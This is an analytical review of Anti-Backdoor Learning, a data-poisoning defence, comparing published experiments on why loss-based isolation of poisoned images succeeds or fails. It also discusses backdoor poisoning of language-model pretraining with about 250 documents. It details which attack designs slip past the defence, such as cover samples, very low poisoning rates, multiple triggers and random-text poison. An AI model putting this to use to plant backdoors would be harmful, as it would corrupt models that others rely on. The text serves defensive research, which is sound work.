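Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tracked the average loss under seven attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them at 1% poisoning. The network learned some of the poisons faster than clean images and others more slowly. One attack mixes random noise into the image at 7.5% opacity. These images were substantially harder for the network to learn than clean ones at a low poisoning rate, but easier at a sufficiently high rate. Alex and colleagues do not say at what rate the order changed, so their finding supports the direction of the linear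 model but not the 2.2% rate it predicts.

ABL and related defences assume that poisoned samples are unusually easy to learn, while other defences assume that they are unusually hard to learn because they conflict with natural features. Each assumption can hold for some attacks and poisoning rates, but a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot tell which one applies.

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned images a defender would catch, which neither set of loss curves shows. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs and isolated the 5% of images with the lowest loss. The poisoned images had a 6 × 6 pixel trigger in the corner and changed labels. ABL found 95% of the poisoned images at a 5% poisoning rate and 2% at a 0.3% rate.

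At the lower rate, 150 images carried the patch, so a recall of 2% means that isolation caught about three of them. The isolated set held 2,500 images, enough room for all 150, so the cut-off cannot explain the low recall. Random isolation would have caught seven or eight. The difference could be chance, but the ranking was clearly no better than guessing at this rate. Chen and colleagues' progressive isolation method, which starts from the images that ABL isolates, found almost none of the poisoned images in the same test.

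A second measurement by Guo and colleagues seems to contradict this. After 10 epochs, they calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random poisoned image has a lower loss than a random clean one. For the patch attack, the area was smaller at the lower poisoning rate but stayed above 0.5, so the poisoned images still tended to have lower losses.

Both results can be true because isolation uses only the samples with the lowest losses. Suppose that the losses of all 150 poisoned images lay between the 10th and 30th percentiles of the clean losses. The area under the curve would be a respectable 0.8 or so, yet isolating the lowest 5% would find no poison. The linear model doesn't reproduce this failure because all its clean images are equally easy. In a real dataset, the losses of the easiest clean images can fall below those of the poisoned images long before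 the average clean loss does.

This test was harder for ABL than one using the default schedule. Guo and colleagues ranked the images after 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while Li and colleagues used 20 epochs at 0.1. Guo and colleagues also don't mention LGA in describing their setup. More training might have given the model time to learn the trigger. They tested only two poisoning rates, 5% and 0.3%, so the recall could have collapsed anywhere between them.

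Still, the result weakens Li and colleagues' argument that an effective attack is almost inevitably easy to learn. At the end of training without a defence, the patch attack had an ASR of 100% at 5% poisoning and 99% at 0.3%, yet ABL found nearly all the poison at 5% and almost none at 0.3%.

### Conflicting results at 1% poisoning

In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, ABL cut the ASR from 99.5% to 3.0% for BadNets, from 97.1% to 3.2% for Trojan, from 99.5% to 8.6% for Blend and from 99.9% to 13.4% for Dynamic. The final ASRs for Blend and Dynamic were lower than at 10% poisoning, where they were 16.2% and 18.5%.

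Li and colleagues write that they expected this improvement. It makes sense if the loss ranking still separates poisoned samples from clean ones, because at 1% poisoning the isolated set is large enough to hold all the poisoned samples.

Alex and colleagues got very different results at the same poisoning rate. They found ABL's unlearning step substantially unstable, so they instead removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained the network from scratch on the rest. The patch attack still had an ASR of 92.4%, compared with 92.9% without defence, and random-noise blending stayed at 99.9%.

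| | Li and colleagues | Alex and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-16-1 | ResNet-50 |
| Optimiser and learning rate | SGD, 0.1 | AdamW, 0.001 |
| LGA before ranking | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Random crops and flips before ranking | No | Yes |
| Images isolated | 500 (1%) | 7,500 (15%) |
| Use of the isolated images | Unlearning | Removal and retraining |
| Patch trigger, ASR before and after | 99.5% → 3.0% | 92.9% → 92.4% |
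| Noise blending, ASR before and after | 99.5% → 8.6% | 99.99% → 99.9% |

The two defenders could get opposite results from the same isolated images because their last steps differ. Suppose both isolated 250 of the 500 poisoned images. Unlearning might still work, since ABL unlearned BadNets at 10% poisoning using a tenth of the poisoned images. Removal would leave the other 250 in the data, a poisoning rate of about 0.5%, and Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks reached nearly 100% ASR at that rate.

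However, the ranking in Alex and colleagues' experiment was probably poor as well. They also tested Spectral Signatures, an older method that looks for outliers in the network's internal features, again removing 15% of the data and retraining the same kind of network. This reduced the ASR of random-noise blending to 1.8%, while removal by low loss left it at 99.9%. The results were similar for blending with a fixed pattern (1.9% against 99.9%) and for a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies (0.9% against 98.7%). Removing 15% of the data was therefore enough to stop these attacks, but ranking by low loss selected the wrong images. The patch attack shows no such contrast, because Spectral Signatures left its ASR at 88.6%.

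The training setup may have contributed to the poor ranking. On CIFAR-10, Alex and colleagues used random crops and flips, which can cut off a corner patch or move it to the other side, so the network should learn the trigger more slowly. Li and colleagues used no augmentation before ranking the images, and Zhao and Wressnegger switch it off while HARVEY sorts the data because they want the network to learn the backdoor steadily. Alex and colleagues also switched it off for the detection stage of their defence, BaDLoss, but mention no such exception for ABL. The comparison may therefore have favoured BaDLoss.

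Their results on GTSRB, where they used no augmentation, are partly consistent with this explanation. The same version of ABL reduced the patch attack from 90.4% to 2.0% and the frequency attack from 99.7% to 8.6%, but both blending attacks stayed above 98%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because the patch attack also had a higher poisoning rate on GTSRB (2% instead of 1%) and the linear model would predict an easier task with 43 classes than with ten.

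The optimiser is less likely to explain the failure. AdamW takes relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients, which should, if anything, help a network learn a rare trigger. The larger network could matter more, as it may have in Zhao and Wressnegger's WaNet tests.

Neither paper measured precision or recall at 1% poisoning. Li and colleagues' low ASRs could have come from a nearly perfect isolated set or from one that contained many clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 88.1% for BadNets, but the middle stage of ABL used data augmentation and the undefended training did not, so the gain could have hidden some damage from unlearning clean images. Augmentation might also account for part of the drop in ASR, because it hinders backdoors, which is why Li and colleagues left it out of the undefended training. The results suggest that ABL as a whole can work at 1% poisoning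 in the original setup, but that low loss alone is not a reliable way to find the poisoned samples at that rate.

### Weak triggers at 10% poisoning

A high poisoning rate does not guarantee success either. The table shows the ASR remaining after ABL in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests at 10% poisoning, with γ tuned to each of the five dirty-label attacks. Without a defence, all five had an ASR above 98%.

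| Dataset and network | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 10.3% | 9.0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 55.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.99% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

ABL stopped the two small fixed-patch triggers, BadNets and Trojan, in every setting. It failed only against Blend and WaNet, which affect the whole image, and only in some settings. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 images in 200 classes, ABL stopped WaNet but failed against Blend. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it stopped Blend but failed against WaNet. Whether a trigger is weak therefore depends on how quickly a particular network learns it relative to the clean images in a particular dataset.

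Zhao and Wressnegger's two Blend results also used different triggers, a Hello Kitty image on CIFAR-10 and random noise on Tiny-ImageNet, both blended in at 10% opacity. Alex and colleagues' slow-learning attack also used faint random noise, so noise may be hard for image networks to learn early in training.

The linear model does not predict the Tiny-ImageNet failure. With 200 classes, c is 0.5%, so at 10% poisoning even a trigger about a third as strong as a class feature should be learned faster than that feature. This prediction fits the other four columns but not Blend. The mismatch is probably because s depends on how strongly a network responds to the trigger, and the trigger's visible or measured size does not determine that response. A linear model on raw pixels would learn the noise easily, because thousands of small changes add up. A convolutional network processes small patches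 of the image first, and faint noise in a small patch may be hard to distinguish from ordinary texture.

Zhao and Wressnegger did not measure ABL's isolation separately, but the overlapping WaNet losses described earlier suggest that ABL failed at isolation rather than unlearning. HARVEY's results suggest that low loss was still informative. HARVEY starts with the half of the data that has the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training, then refines it over many rounds. It found 98.5% of the WaNet poison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 99.9% of the Blend poison on Tiny-ImageNet. The initial half must have contained enough poison for this to work, even though ABL's lowest 1% may not have. As in Guo and colleagues' patch experiment, the lowest-loss samples can be a poor selection even when the ranking as a whole is informative.

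ABL can still work well when the average loss on poisoned samples falls slowly. It reduced the ASR of Feature Collision and the Latent Backdoor Attack, the two slower attacks on internal features in Li and colleagues' plots, to below 0.1%. It did worse against Blend and Dynamic, although the network fit their poisoned samples almost at once. How fast the average loss falls in the first few epochs is therefore a poor guide to how well ABL works.

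### Cover samples

Attackers can also slow the learning of a trigger on purpose. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who keeps the poisoned losses above γ, but wrote that it was unclear how to do this without interfering with the training procedure. Guo and colleagues show that an attacker can do it by changing only the data.

The AdapBlend attack adds "cover samples" to the dataset alongside the poisoned images. Cover samples carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which weakens the association the network learns between the trigger and the target class. AdapBlend also uses a different version of the trigger in training than at test time.

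ABL found 0% of the poisoned images, to the nearest per cent, at both 5% and 0.3% poisoning. The area under the ROC curve was below 0.5 in both cases, so the network tended to fit clean images before poisoned ones. Isolating the images with the lowest losses would therefore catch fewer poisoned images than picking at random. At one of these rates, ABL found 95% of the ordinary patch poison.

The trade-off is a less reliable backdoor. Without a defence, AdapBlend had an ASR of 82% at 5% poisoning and 51% at 0.3%, compared with 100% and 99% for the patch. An attack that works half the time can still be a serious threat.

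AdapBlend and the patch attack differ in both their triggers and their use of cover samples, so this comparison cannot show which difference caused the failure. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of cover samples alone by adding them to the patch attack at 5% poisoning. The poisoned losses stayed well above the clean ones with cover samples, while the network learned the backdoor without them. The test used one component of their defence, which trains only on images whose labels look consistent, so the effect in ordinary training could be smaller.

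The linear model does not capture the effect at its first step, because cover samples spread evenly over the classes push the trigger towards all classes equally and leave the margins unchanged. The resistance builds up later, when the model starts to assign cover samples to the target class and their losses rise.

The original WaNet attack adds randomly warped images with correct labels so that the network learns one specific warp and ignores others. Zhao and Wressnegger kept this noise component when they adapted WaNet to data poisoning. It may partly explain why WaNet is harder to isolate than BadNets, but they did not test WaNet without it.

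### How few missed poisons are enough

Missing some poisoned samples matters because a backdoor often needs far fewer than thousands of them. On CIFAR-10, Trojan and Dynamic can succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images, and Guo and colleagues' patch attack reached 99% success with 150. In Alex and colleagues' tests, Narcissus reached 76% with 25.

For a defender who removes the isolated images and retrains, these numbers set a minimum recall. If the dataset has N images and the defender can afford to leave at most m poisoned ones behind, then

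recall ≥ 1 − m / (ρN).

The table applies this to CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Recall needed to leave at most 50 | Recall needed to leave at most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 500 | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 66.7% | 97.3% |

Isolation needs somewhat lower recall at low poisoning rates because there is less poison to find, but the recall it achieves falls much faster. At 0.3% poisoning, a defender would have to find at least two-thirds of the patch images to leave 50 or fewer undetected, and ABL found 2% of them.

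The column for four images is based on a finding in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Their method, E2ABL, attaches a second, shallow classifier to the network's early layers to catch the poison, while the main classifier trains on the images that seem clean. They varied the size of this clean set on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning and saw a noticeable rise in ASR even when fewer than five poisoned images slipped into it. They do not report the size of the rise, so the finding does not show that five images are enough for a successful attack.

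Their detection results fit the same pattern. For five of the nine attacks, E2ABL caught all the poison in its suspect set, the 20% of images whose loss had dropped most, and the final ASR was below 2%. For the other four, it caught between 91.6% and 99.8% of the poison, and the final ASR ranged from 3.2% to 25.6%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher ASRs to the missed images, but those four attacks may also be harder to defend against for other reasons.

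Missing some poisoned images hurts ABL itself less, because unlearning a few hundred poisoned images can disable the trigger on the rest. But ABL still needs to isolate those few hundred. If the isolated set contains three poisoned images and 2,497 clean ones, as in the 0.3% patch experiment, unlearning does little to the backdoor and mostly harms performance on the clean task.

Larger datasets could make the problem worse. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models during pretraining at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoning rate needed for a backdoor therefore fell as the dataset grew.

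A fixed isolation rate works poorly when poisoned documents are very rare. In a collection of 10 million documents, isolating 1% means flagging 100,000. Even if all 250 poisoned documents were among them, precision would be 0.25%. The linear model also suggests that the ranking would get worse as the dataset grows, because the influence of the 250 poisoned documents stays the same while that of the clean text increases.

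Souly and colleagues did not test isolation by loss, and language-model pretraining differs from the image experiments in ways that affect it. Models often see each document only about once, so a defender may have no second pass in which to compare how well the model has fit them. In the pretraining experiments, the poisoned documents contained random text to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. No model can predict random text well, so those documents would keep a high loss even after the backdoor had formed, and a defender looking for the lowest losses would rank them near the end.

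## High poisoning rates and several backdoors at once

Isolation can also fall short when every image it selects is poisoned. If an attacker poisons half of CIFAR-10, the 500 images that ABL isolates may all carry the trigger, but another 24,500 poisoned images remain in the training data. The defence then depends on whether unlearning those 500 disables the trigger on the rest. A similar problem arises when the dataset contains several triggers and the isolated images carry only one of them.

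### Easier ranking, more poison left behind

A higher poisoning rate helps the ranking because more images push the network to learn the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2022 benchmark, gives an extreme example from CL, a clean-label attack, on CIFAR-10. None of the 500 images that ABL isolated carried the trigger at 5% poisoning, but all 500 did at 10%.

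The poisoning rate may not be the only cause of this jump. On CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack at a 10% rate poisons every image in the target class, so no clean images of that class were left to rank among the poisoned ones.

Wu and colleagues also tracked gradients during training on Blend. At every poisoning rate they tried, poisoned images had larger gradients than clean images, and those gradients were more similar to each other. They argue that at 0.1% poisoning there are too few poisoned images to dominate the updates. This agrees with the linear model above, in which the push from the trigger grows in proportion to ρ. With BadNets, however, the poisoned loss sometimes fell more slowly than the clean loss, which they attribute to data augmentation disrupting the small patch.

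Isolation leaves more poison behind when the poisoning rate is high. Wu and colleagues tested five defences that filter out suspected poison, and in most cases the final ASR rose with the poisoning rate. They suggest that these filters miss more poisoned images when there are more to find. ABL must also miss more at high poisoning rates, because its isolation rate p is fixed and its recall cannot exceed p/ρ, where ρ is the poisoning rate.

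### Why other repairs fail with 1% isolated

Li and colleagues compared ABL's unlearning with ten other ways of using the isolated images, all against BadNets at 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10. Some methods alter the isolated images or their labels and train on them again, while others discard them and fine-tune or retrain on the rest. The table shows the final ASR.

| Repair method | 1% isolated | 20% isolated |
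|---|---|---|
| Add noise to the isolated images | 100% | 57.5% |
| Add noise where the gradient is largest | 100% | 47.7% |
| Shuffle the isolated labels | 99.98% | 30.2% |
| Give each isolated image a random label | 99.92% | 75.1% |
| Smooth the isolated labels | 100% | 99.8% |
| Relabel with a network trained on the rest | 100% | 21.3% |
| Discard, fine-tune all layers | 100% | 99.1% |
| Discard, fine-tune the last layers | 100% | 22.3% |
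| Discard, fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet | 100% | 12.2% |
| Discard, retrain from scratch | 100% | 11.2% |
| ABL's gradient ascent | 3.0% | 3.0% |

With 1% of the training data isolated, all ten alternatives left the ASR at 99.9% or more. ABL's results are identical in both comparisons, down to the second decimal of its clean accuracy, so both rows probably come from the same run at 1% isolation.

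Li and colleagues suggest that the alternatives may fail because poisoned images equal to 9% of the dataset remain in the supposedly clean set. The results at 20% isolation support this, since eight of the ten methods improved a great deal once isolation had caught more of the poison. The details of the methods also make their failure at 1% unsurprising:

- Shuffling labels does nothing if all the isolated images are poisoned, because they all have the same label.
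- Relabelling relies on a network trained on the other 4,500 poisoned images. That network has the backdoor too, so it gives triggered images the target label again.
- Random labels change about 450 of the 500 isolated labels. About 4,550 of the 5,000 triggered images still have the target label, so a network that fits these labels would give the target class a probability of about 91% and choose it almost every time.

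ABL's unlearning formula gives the isolated images much more weight. Because it averages the loss over each set separately, 500 images count as much as the other 49,500 combined. Suppose that all poisoned images affect the network in the same way. The net push against the backdoor is then the poisoned share of the isolated set minus the poisoned share of the remaining set. If q is the precision, this equals

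q − (ρ − qp) / (1 − p) = (q − ρ) / (1 − p).

The push is positive whenever precision is higher than the poisoning rate, that is, when isolation does better than random selection. At 10% poisoning with perfect precision, the formula gives a push of 0.91, close to the maximum of about 1. This value is calculated rather than measured, but it shows how a recall of 10% can be enough for unlearning.

### Unlearning at 50% and 70% poisoning

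Li and colleagues then tested poisoning rates of 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10, keeping the isolation rate at 1%. The table includes their results at 10% poisoning for comparison. The net push assumes perfect precision, and the last four columns give the ASR after ABL.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images left | Net push | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,500 | 0.91 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
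| 50% | 24,500 | 0.51 | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 34,500 | 0.30 | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

ABL's results at a 50% poisoning rate are impressive given that it isolated only one in fifty of the poisoned images. Without a defence, all four attacks had a 100% attack success rate. At a 70% poisoning rate, ABL still stopped BadNets but failed against Blend and Dynamic.

The calculated push falls by two-thirds as the poisoning rate rises from 10% to 70%, which fits the general trend but doesn't explain the differences between attacks. Those differences probably depend on how well unlearning one poisoned image carries over to others. Every BadNets image has the same patch, so unlearning 500 of them should affect the rest. Dynamic uses a different trigger for each image, so 500 examples may represent the other 34,500 poorly. Blend is harder to explain this way because its trigger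 is also fixed.

Li and colleagues did not report precision at these rates, so it is an inference that the unlearning step failed rather than the isolation step. The inference is fairly safe, because even random selection would give 70% precision at the highest rate. But the formula shows that 70% precision would not be enough at that rate, because the net push would be zero. A moderate number of clean images in the isolated set could therefore have contributed to the failure.

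Isolating more images might help, although no one seems to have tested it at these rates. According to the formula, raising p from 1% to 5% at 50% poisoning only raises the push from 0.51 to 0.53. Any benefit would have to come from the greater variety of isolated images, which could matter for a trigger like Dynamic.

Li and colleagues respond to the failure at 70% poisoning by saying that nobody should train on such a dataset. This is reasonable for the datasets they tested. If the attacker draws images evenly from all ten classes, 73% of the CIFAR-10 labels would be the target class at that rate, and counting the labels would reveal the attack. The network would also perform noticeably worse. At 50% poisoning, clean accuracy without a defence was between 66% and 75%, compared with 89% for a network trained on clean data.

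The response is incomplete, however, because defenders who do not know the poisoning rate would need some other check to decide whether to reject the data. Label counts are less informative when classes naturally differ in size or when the attacker uses several target classes. The decline also starts before 70%, since at 50% about a quarter of triggered images were still classified as the target class under Blend and Dynamic. Li and colleagues also judge isolation rates below 5% favourably at 70% poisoning, but their own results for Blend and Dynamic contradict this.

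Very high poisoning rates are less of a practical threat than very low ones. Most of these attacks already succeed at 0.5% poisoning, so an attacker has little reason to poison half the dataset.

### Several triggers with different target classes

A dataset can contain several backdoors even when the total poisoning rate is modest, for instance if several attackers tampered with it independently. Suppose triggers A and B each appear in 5% of CIFAR-10 and have different target classes. If the network learns A slightly faster, all 500 isolated images could carry A, giving 100% precision but zero recall for B.

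The formula for the net push also applies to each trigger separately. If ρ_k is the share of the dataset that carries trigger k, and q_k is the share of the isolated set that carries it, the push against that trigger is

(q_k − ρ_k) / (1 − p).

For A, this is 0.96. For B, it is −0.05, so the last stage of training slightly reinforces B while removing A. Unlearning could still weaken B if the network uses similar features for both triggers, but the formula does not predict this when the triggers look different and have different target classes.

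Networks can learn many triggers at once. Li, He and colleagues (2024) poisoned datasets with ten types of trigger in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*. On CIFAR-10, the triggers largely coexisted with high success rates at a total poisoning rate of 10%. The parallel version of their attack splits the poisoned images evenly among the triggers, so each of the ten gets 500 images at that rate. A single trigger could therefore fill ABL's default isolated set.

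Li, He and colleagues also found that some triggers overwrite others, and that when attackers poison the data one after another, one trigger can activate another's backdoor. In that case, unlearning one trigger might weaken another, but they did not test this. None of the removal methods they tried fully eliminated any of the ten triggers. The methods they name include fine-tuning and pruning but not ABL, so the result does not show how ABL would perform.

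### The multi-attack experiment

In the closest test of isolation, Alex and colleagues put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once, poisoning about 8% of it, and six into GTSRB, poisoning about 10%. No image carried more than one trigger. They used the same remove-and-retrain version of ABL as in their single-attack tests, again removing 15% of the images.

The table gives the ASR with all attacks present, before and after this defence. The "alone" columns give the ASR after the defence when the dataset contained only that attack.

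| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, ABL | CIFAR-10, ABL, alone | GTSRB, no defence | GTSRB, ABL | GTSRB, ABL, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.6% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Single pixel | 35.0% | 71.3% | 57.9% | 93.1% | 93.9% | 2.4% |
| Noise blending | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 52.9% | 98.6% |
| Pattern blending | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
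| Sinusoid | 45.4% | 62.9% | 39.1% | 49.4% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| Narcissus | 99.9% | 5.0% | 81.6% | – | – | – |
| Frequency | 99.98% | 14.9% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 81.1% | 63.9% | 81.3% | 89.2% | 86.2% | 45.4% |

On GTSRB, the defence almost eliminated the patch and frequency attacks when each was used alone but had no effect on either when the dataset combined several attacks. The single-pixel attack was weak alone even without a defence, with an ASR of 1%, but reached 93% in combination. Alex and colleagues suspect that the patch, which sits in the same corner as the pixel, teaches the network to pay attention to that area.

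On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the average ASR after the defence was lower with seven attacks than with one, because the defence nearly eliminated Narcissus and greatly reduced the frequency attack only when the other attacks were present. Adding backdoors therefore does not always make removing low-loss samples less effective.

Alex and colleagues attribute ABL's weakness partly to the limited size of the isolated set, which images from one attack may fill if they have the lowest losses. This could easily happen with ABL's default of 500 images. But it cannot fully explain their results, because their version removed 7,500 images from CIFAR-10, which had only about 4,000 poisoned ones, and about 5,900 from GTSRB, which had about 3,900. Any poisoned images that the defence missed must have had higher losses than many clean images, so the ranking was also at fault.

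The loss curves that Alex and colleagues plotted for the combined CIFAR-10 dataset support this. Losses for Narcissus and the frequency attack, the two attacks that the defence stopped, started above the clean losses and ended below them. Single-pixel losses stayed above the clean losses, and patch losses followed the clean losses fairly closely. The average training loss also spiked at epochs 2 and 21, and such instability is a particular risk for a method that ranks images at a single epoch.

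The experiment measured final ASRs and average losses, but not how many images of each attack the defence removed. It is therefore likely, but not shown, that the backdoors survived because the defence missed poisoned images. The claim that unlearning one trigger leaves another intact has even less direct support, because this version of ABL did no unlearning.

With BaDLoss, Alex and colleagues' own defence, the ASR for noise blending on CIFAR-10 is 6.2% in one table and 29.7% in another, at what appear to be the same settings. Differences of 20 points between single runs may therefore mean little, but the changes of about 90 points for the patch and frequency attacks on GTSRB are much harder to attribute to variation between runs.

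The 2024 preprint and the version published at ICLR in 2025 report the same ABL figures for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but describe the target classes differently. In the preprint, each attack targets a different class, but in the conference paper the targets are chosen at random and can repeat. Some triggers may therefore have shared a class, which makes the experiment a less clean test of separate backdoors.

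The conference version adds Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images. With five attacks and about 9% of the images poisoned, the ABL version reduced the average ASR from 72.8% to 32.8%. The results were again uneven, with an ASR of 1.0% for the frequency attack and 78.4% for the sinusoid attack. The conference version also includes tests on the full ImageNet dataset of 1.2 million images, where five attacks reached an average ASR of 88.6% with only 0.28% of the images poisoned. Alex and colleagues did not run ABL on this dataset. Isolating 1% of it would set aside more images than were poisoned, so success would depend on whether the poisoned images ranked within that 1%.

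### One trigger with several target classes

An attacker can also use a single trigger whose target class depends on what the image shows. For example, the model might classify cats with the trigger as dogs, and lorries with the trigger as ships. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 white square as the trigger, 5% poisoning and between one and ten target classes.

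The poisoned loss dropped rapidly only when there was one target class. With ten target classes, it was higher than the clean loss, so isolating the images with the lowest loss would mostly select clean ones. The trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the network has to recognise the original class and then apply the attacker's mapping, which is at least as hard as the ordinary task. The linear model from the previous section could not learn such a ten-class cycle, because it adds the same trigger scores to every image regardless of its class.

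Wang and colleagues found ABL ineffective against these attacks. They saw a similar decline in The Victim and the Beneficiary, another defence that relies on the model learning the poison quickly early in training. With this defence, the ASR was 0.7% for one target class, 4.6% for two, 58.9% for five and 85.4% for ten.

Wang and colleagues distinguish this attack, which uses a single shared trigger, from one that uses a separate trigger for each target class, which they regard as a simple combination of ordinary backdoors. A defence based on prediction stability kept the ASR of the separate-trigger attack below 40% at all four numbers of target classes they tried, while the ASR of the shared-trigger attack reached 72.5% at ten classes. They did not make this comparison with ABL, which isolates only a small set of samples and so could still miss some of the separate triggers.

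A mapping with several target classes is harder to learn, so the backdoor is weaker when few samples are poisoned. At 0.2% poisoning and without a defence, the attack success rate was 87.8% with one target class and 43.8% with ten. Wang and colleagues recovered part of this loss by grouping similar classes and assigning each group a target class that the network represents very differently.

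## Poisons whose labels are already correct

In clean-label poisoning, a poisoned picture labelled "aeroplane" really does show an aeroplane. The network can fit it from the wings and the sky, as it fits any other aeroplane, and may not need the trigger. If the picture showed a cat instead, the network would have to use the trigger or memorise the picture. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives this match between content and label as the reason clean-label attacks are commonly considered harder to carry out.

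Unlike a dirty-label poison, a clean-label poison with intact class features does not contradict its label, so its loss should be close to or lower than that of ordinary target-class images. If isolation fails, the likely reason is that the losses of poisoned and clean aeroplanes overlap.

In the linear model of learning order, a clean-label poison has a margin of cr² + ρs², compared with cr² for a clean image. The poison's relative lead, ρs²/(cr²), depends on ρ/c, the share of the target class that the attacker poisons.

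### Three designs

SIG adds a faint wave to an aeroplane image but leaves the aeroplane intact, so the network has two cues for the same label. The poisoned images should be somewhat easier to fit than clean aeroplanes if half the class carries the wave, but barely easier if only a few images do.

In CL, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains, the attacker perturbs target-class images towards other classes, which makes them harder to learn, and then adds the trigger. In Zhao and Wressnegger's version, the noise changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Because the noise damages the class features, the trigger is easier to learn. CL images should have higher losses than clean aeroplanes until the network learns the trigger, and much lower losses afterwards. The loss gap should therefore be large, but it may appear late in training.

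Narcissus optimises its trigger using representative examples of the target class. *Narcissus* (2022), which introduced the attack, reports success after poisoning 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set, which is 25 images on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes this to the trigger's features being as persistent as the class's own. The network can presumably learn to respond to such features largely from clean aeroplanes, so the poisoned images need not stand out. If the trigger is as strong as the class feature, their lead in the linear model is only 0.5%.

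### The cap on the poisoning rate

Clean-label poisoning can affect at most 10% of CIFAR-10, which is the target class's share of the data, so the cap is lower for datasets with more classes. The table shows the cap for one target class and the highest precision ABL can reach at that cap with its default isolation rate of 1%.

| Dataset | Classes | Highest ρ | Highest precision at 1% isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
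| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.5% | 50% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | about 0.1% | about 10% |

On datasets with many classes, the default cut-off is therefore too high for any clean-label attack on a single class. ABL can still remove the backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger used CL to poison all 500 images of one Tiny-ImageNet class. At least half of the 1,000 images ABL isolated must have been clean, yet the ASR fell from 99.99% to 0.01%. With perfect ranking, the net push against the trigger would still be about 0.5.

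The cap also lowers precision for methods without a fixed cut-off. HARVEY found 99% of these CL images with a precision of 68%, compared with 89% to 99.5% on the five dirty-label attacks. These figures imply that it isolated about 235 clean images under CL and between 50 and 1,200 under the others. The number of clean images isolated under CL was therefore within the usual range, but precision was lower because there was only a twentieth as much poison to find. All 235 must have come from other classes, because the attack had poisoned every image in the target class.

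The cap also raises a question about the poisoning rates Li and colleagues report. They describe SIG and CL, like their other attacks, as poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, which would mean every aeroplane image. But they list the same rate for SIG on GTSRB, where 10% of the training set would be about 3,900 images and no class has as many as 2,300. The GTSRB rate must therefore be a percentage of something else, most likely the target class.

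This also casts some doubt on the CIFAR-10 figure, and the CIFAR-10 results don't settle the matter. Li and colleagues repeated both attacks at a rate they call 1%, and the undefended ASR fell from 99.5% to 62.1% for SIG and from 99.8% to 54.4% for CL. If both rates are shares of the same total, the attacker poisoned either 5,000 aeroplanes at the higher rate and 500 at the lower, or 500 and 50. An ASR of 62% from 50 SIG images would be surprisingly high, given that Alex and colleagues got 18.9% from 500, though with a different network and training setup. But clean accuracy was about 84% at both rates, which is also surprising if the higher rate put a trigger on every aeroplane.

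If the 10% is a share of the training data, as stated, the test had no clean aeroplanes for the poison to overlap with, so it could not show the failure that clean-label poisoning is most likely to cause.

### How much of the poison ABL finds

Chen and colleagues measured how well ABL isolates poisoned samples on CIFAR-10. Recall was 90.6% for SIG and 92.5% for CL, with false positive rates of 0.49% and 1.44%.

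The attack settings list 8% poisoning for both SIG and CL, but these results fit 5%. DBD, another defence in the same comparison, treats half the dataset, or 25,000 images, as suspect. Its recall and false positive rate give a total of 25,000 flagged images only if about 2,500 images were poisoned. On that basis, ABL isolated about 2,500 images for SIG and 3,000 for CL. Its cut-off was therefore close to the true poisoning rate ρ and differed between attacks. A defender who does not know ρ could not set the cut-off this way.

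*ASSET* (2023), a paper on detecting poisoned data, also used ABL's loss ranking as a detector on CIFAR-10, against attacks that included Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger attack. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, the training images in such attacks do not contain the trigger, but the attacker alters them slightly so that the network represents them much like triggered images. Judging by the published rates, ABL isolated about 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, so this cut-off also depended on the true poisoning rate.

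In the table, the numbers of isolated images and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The last column assumes the worst case for overlap, in which every clean image isolated by mistake belongs to the target class.

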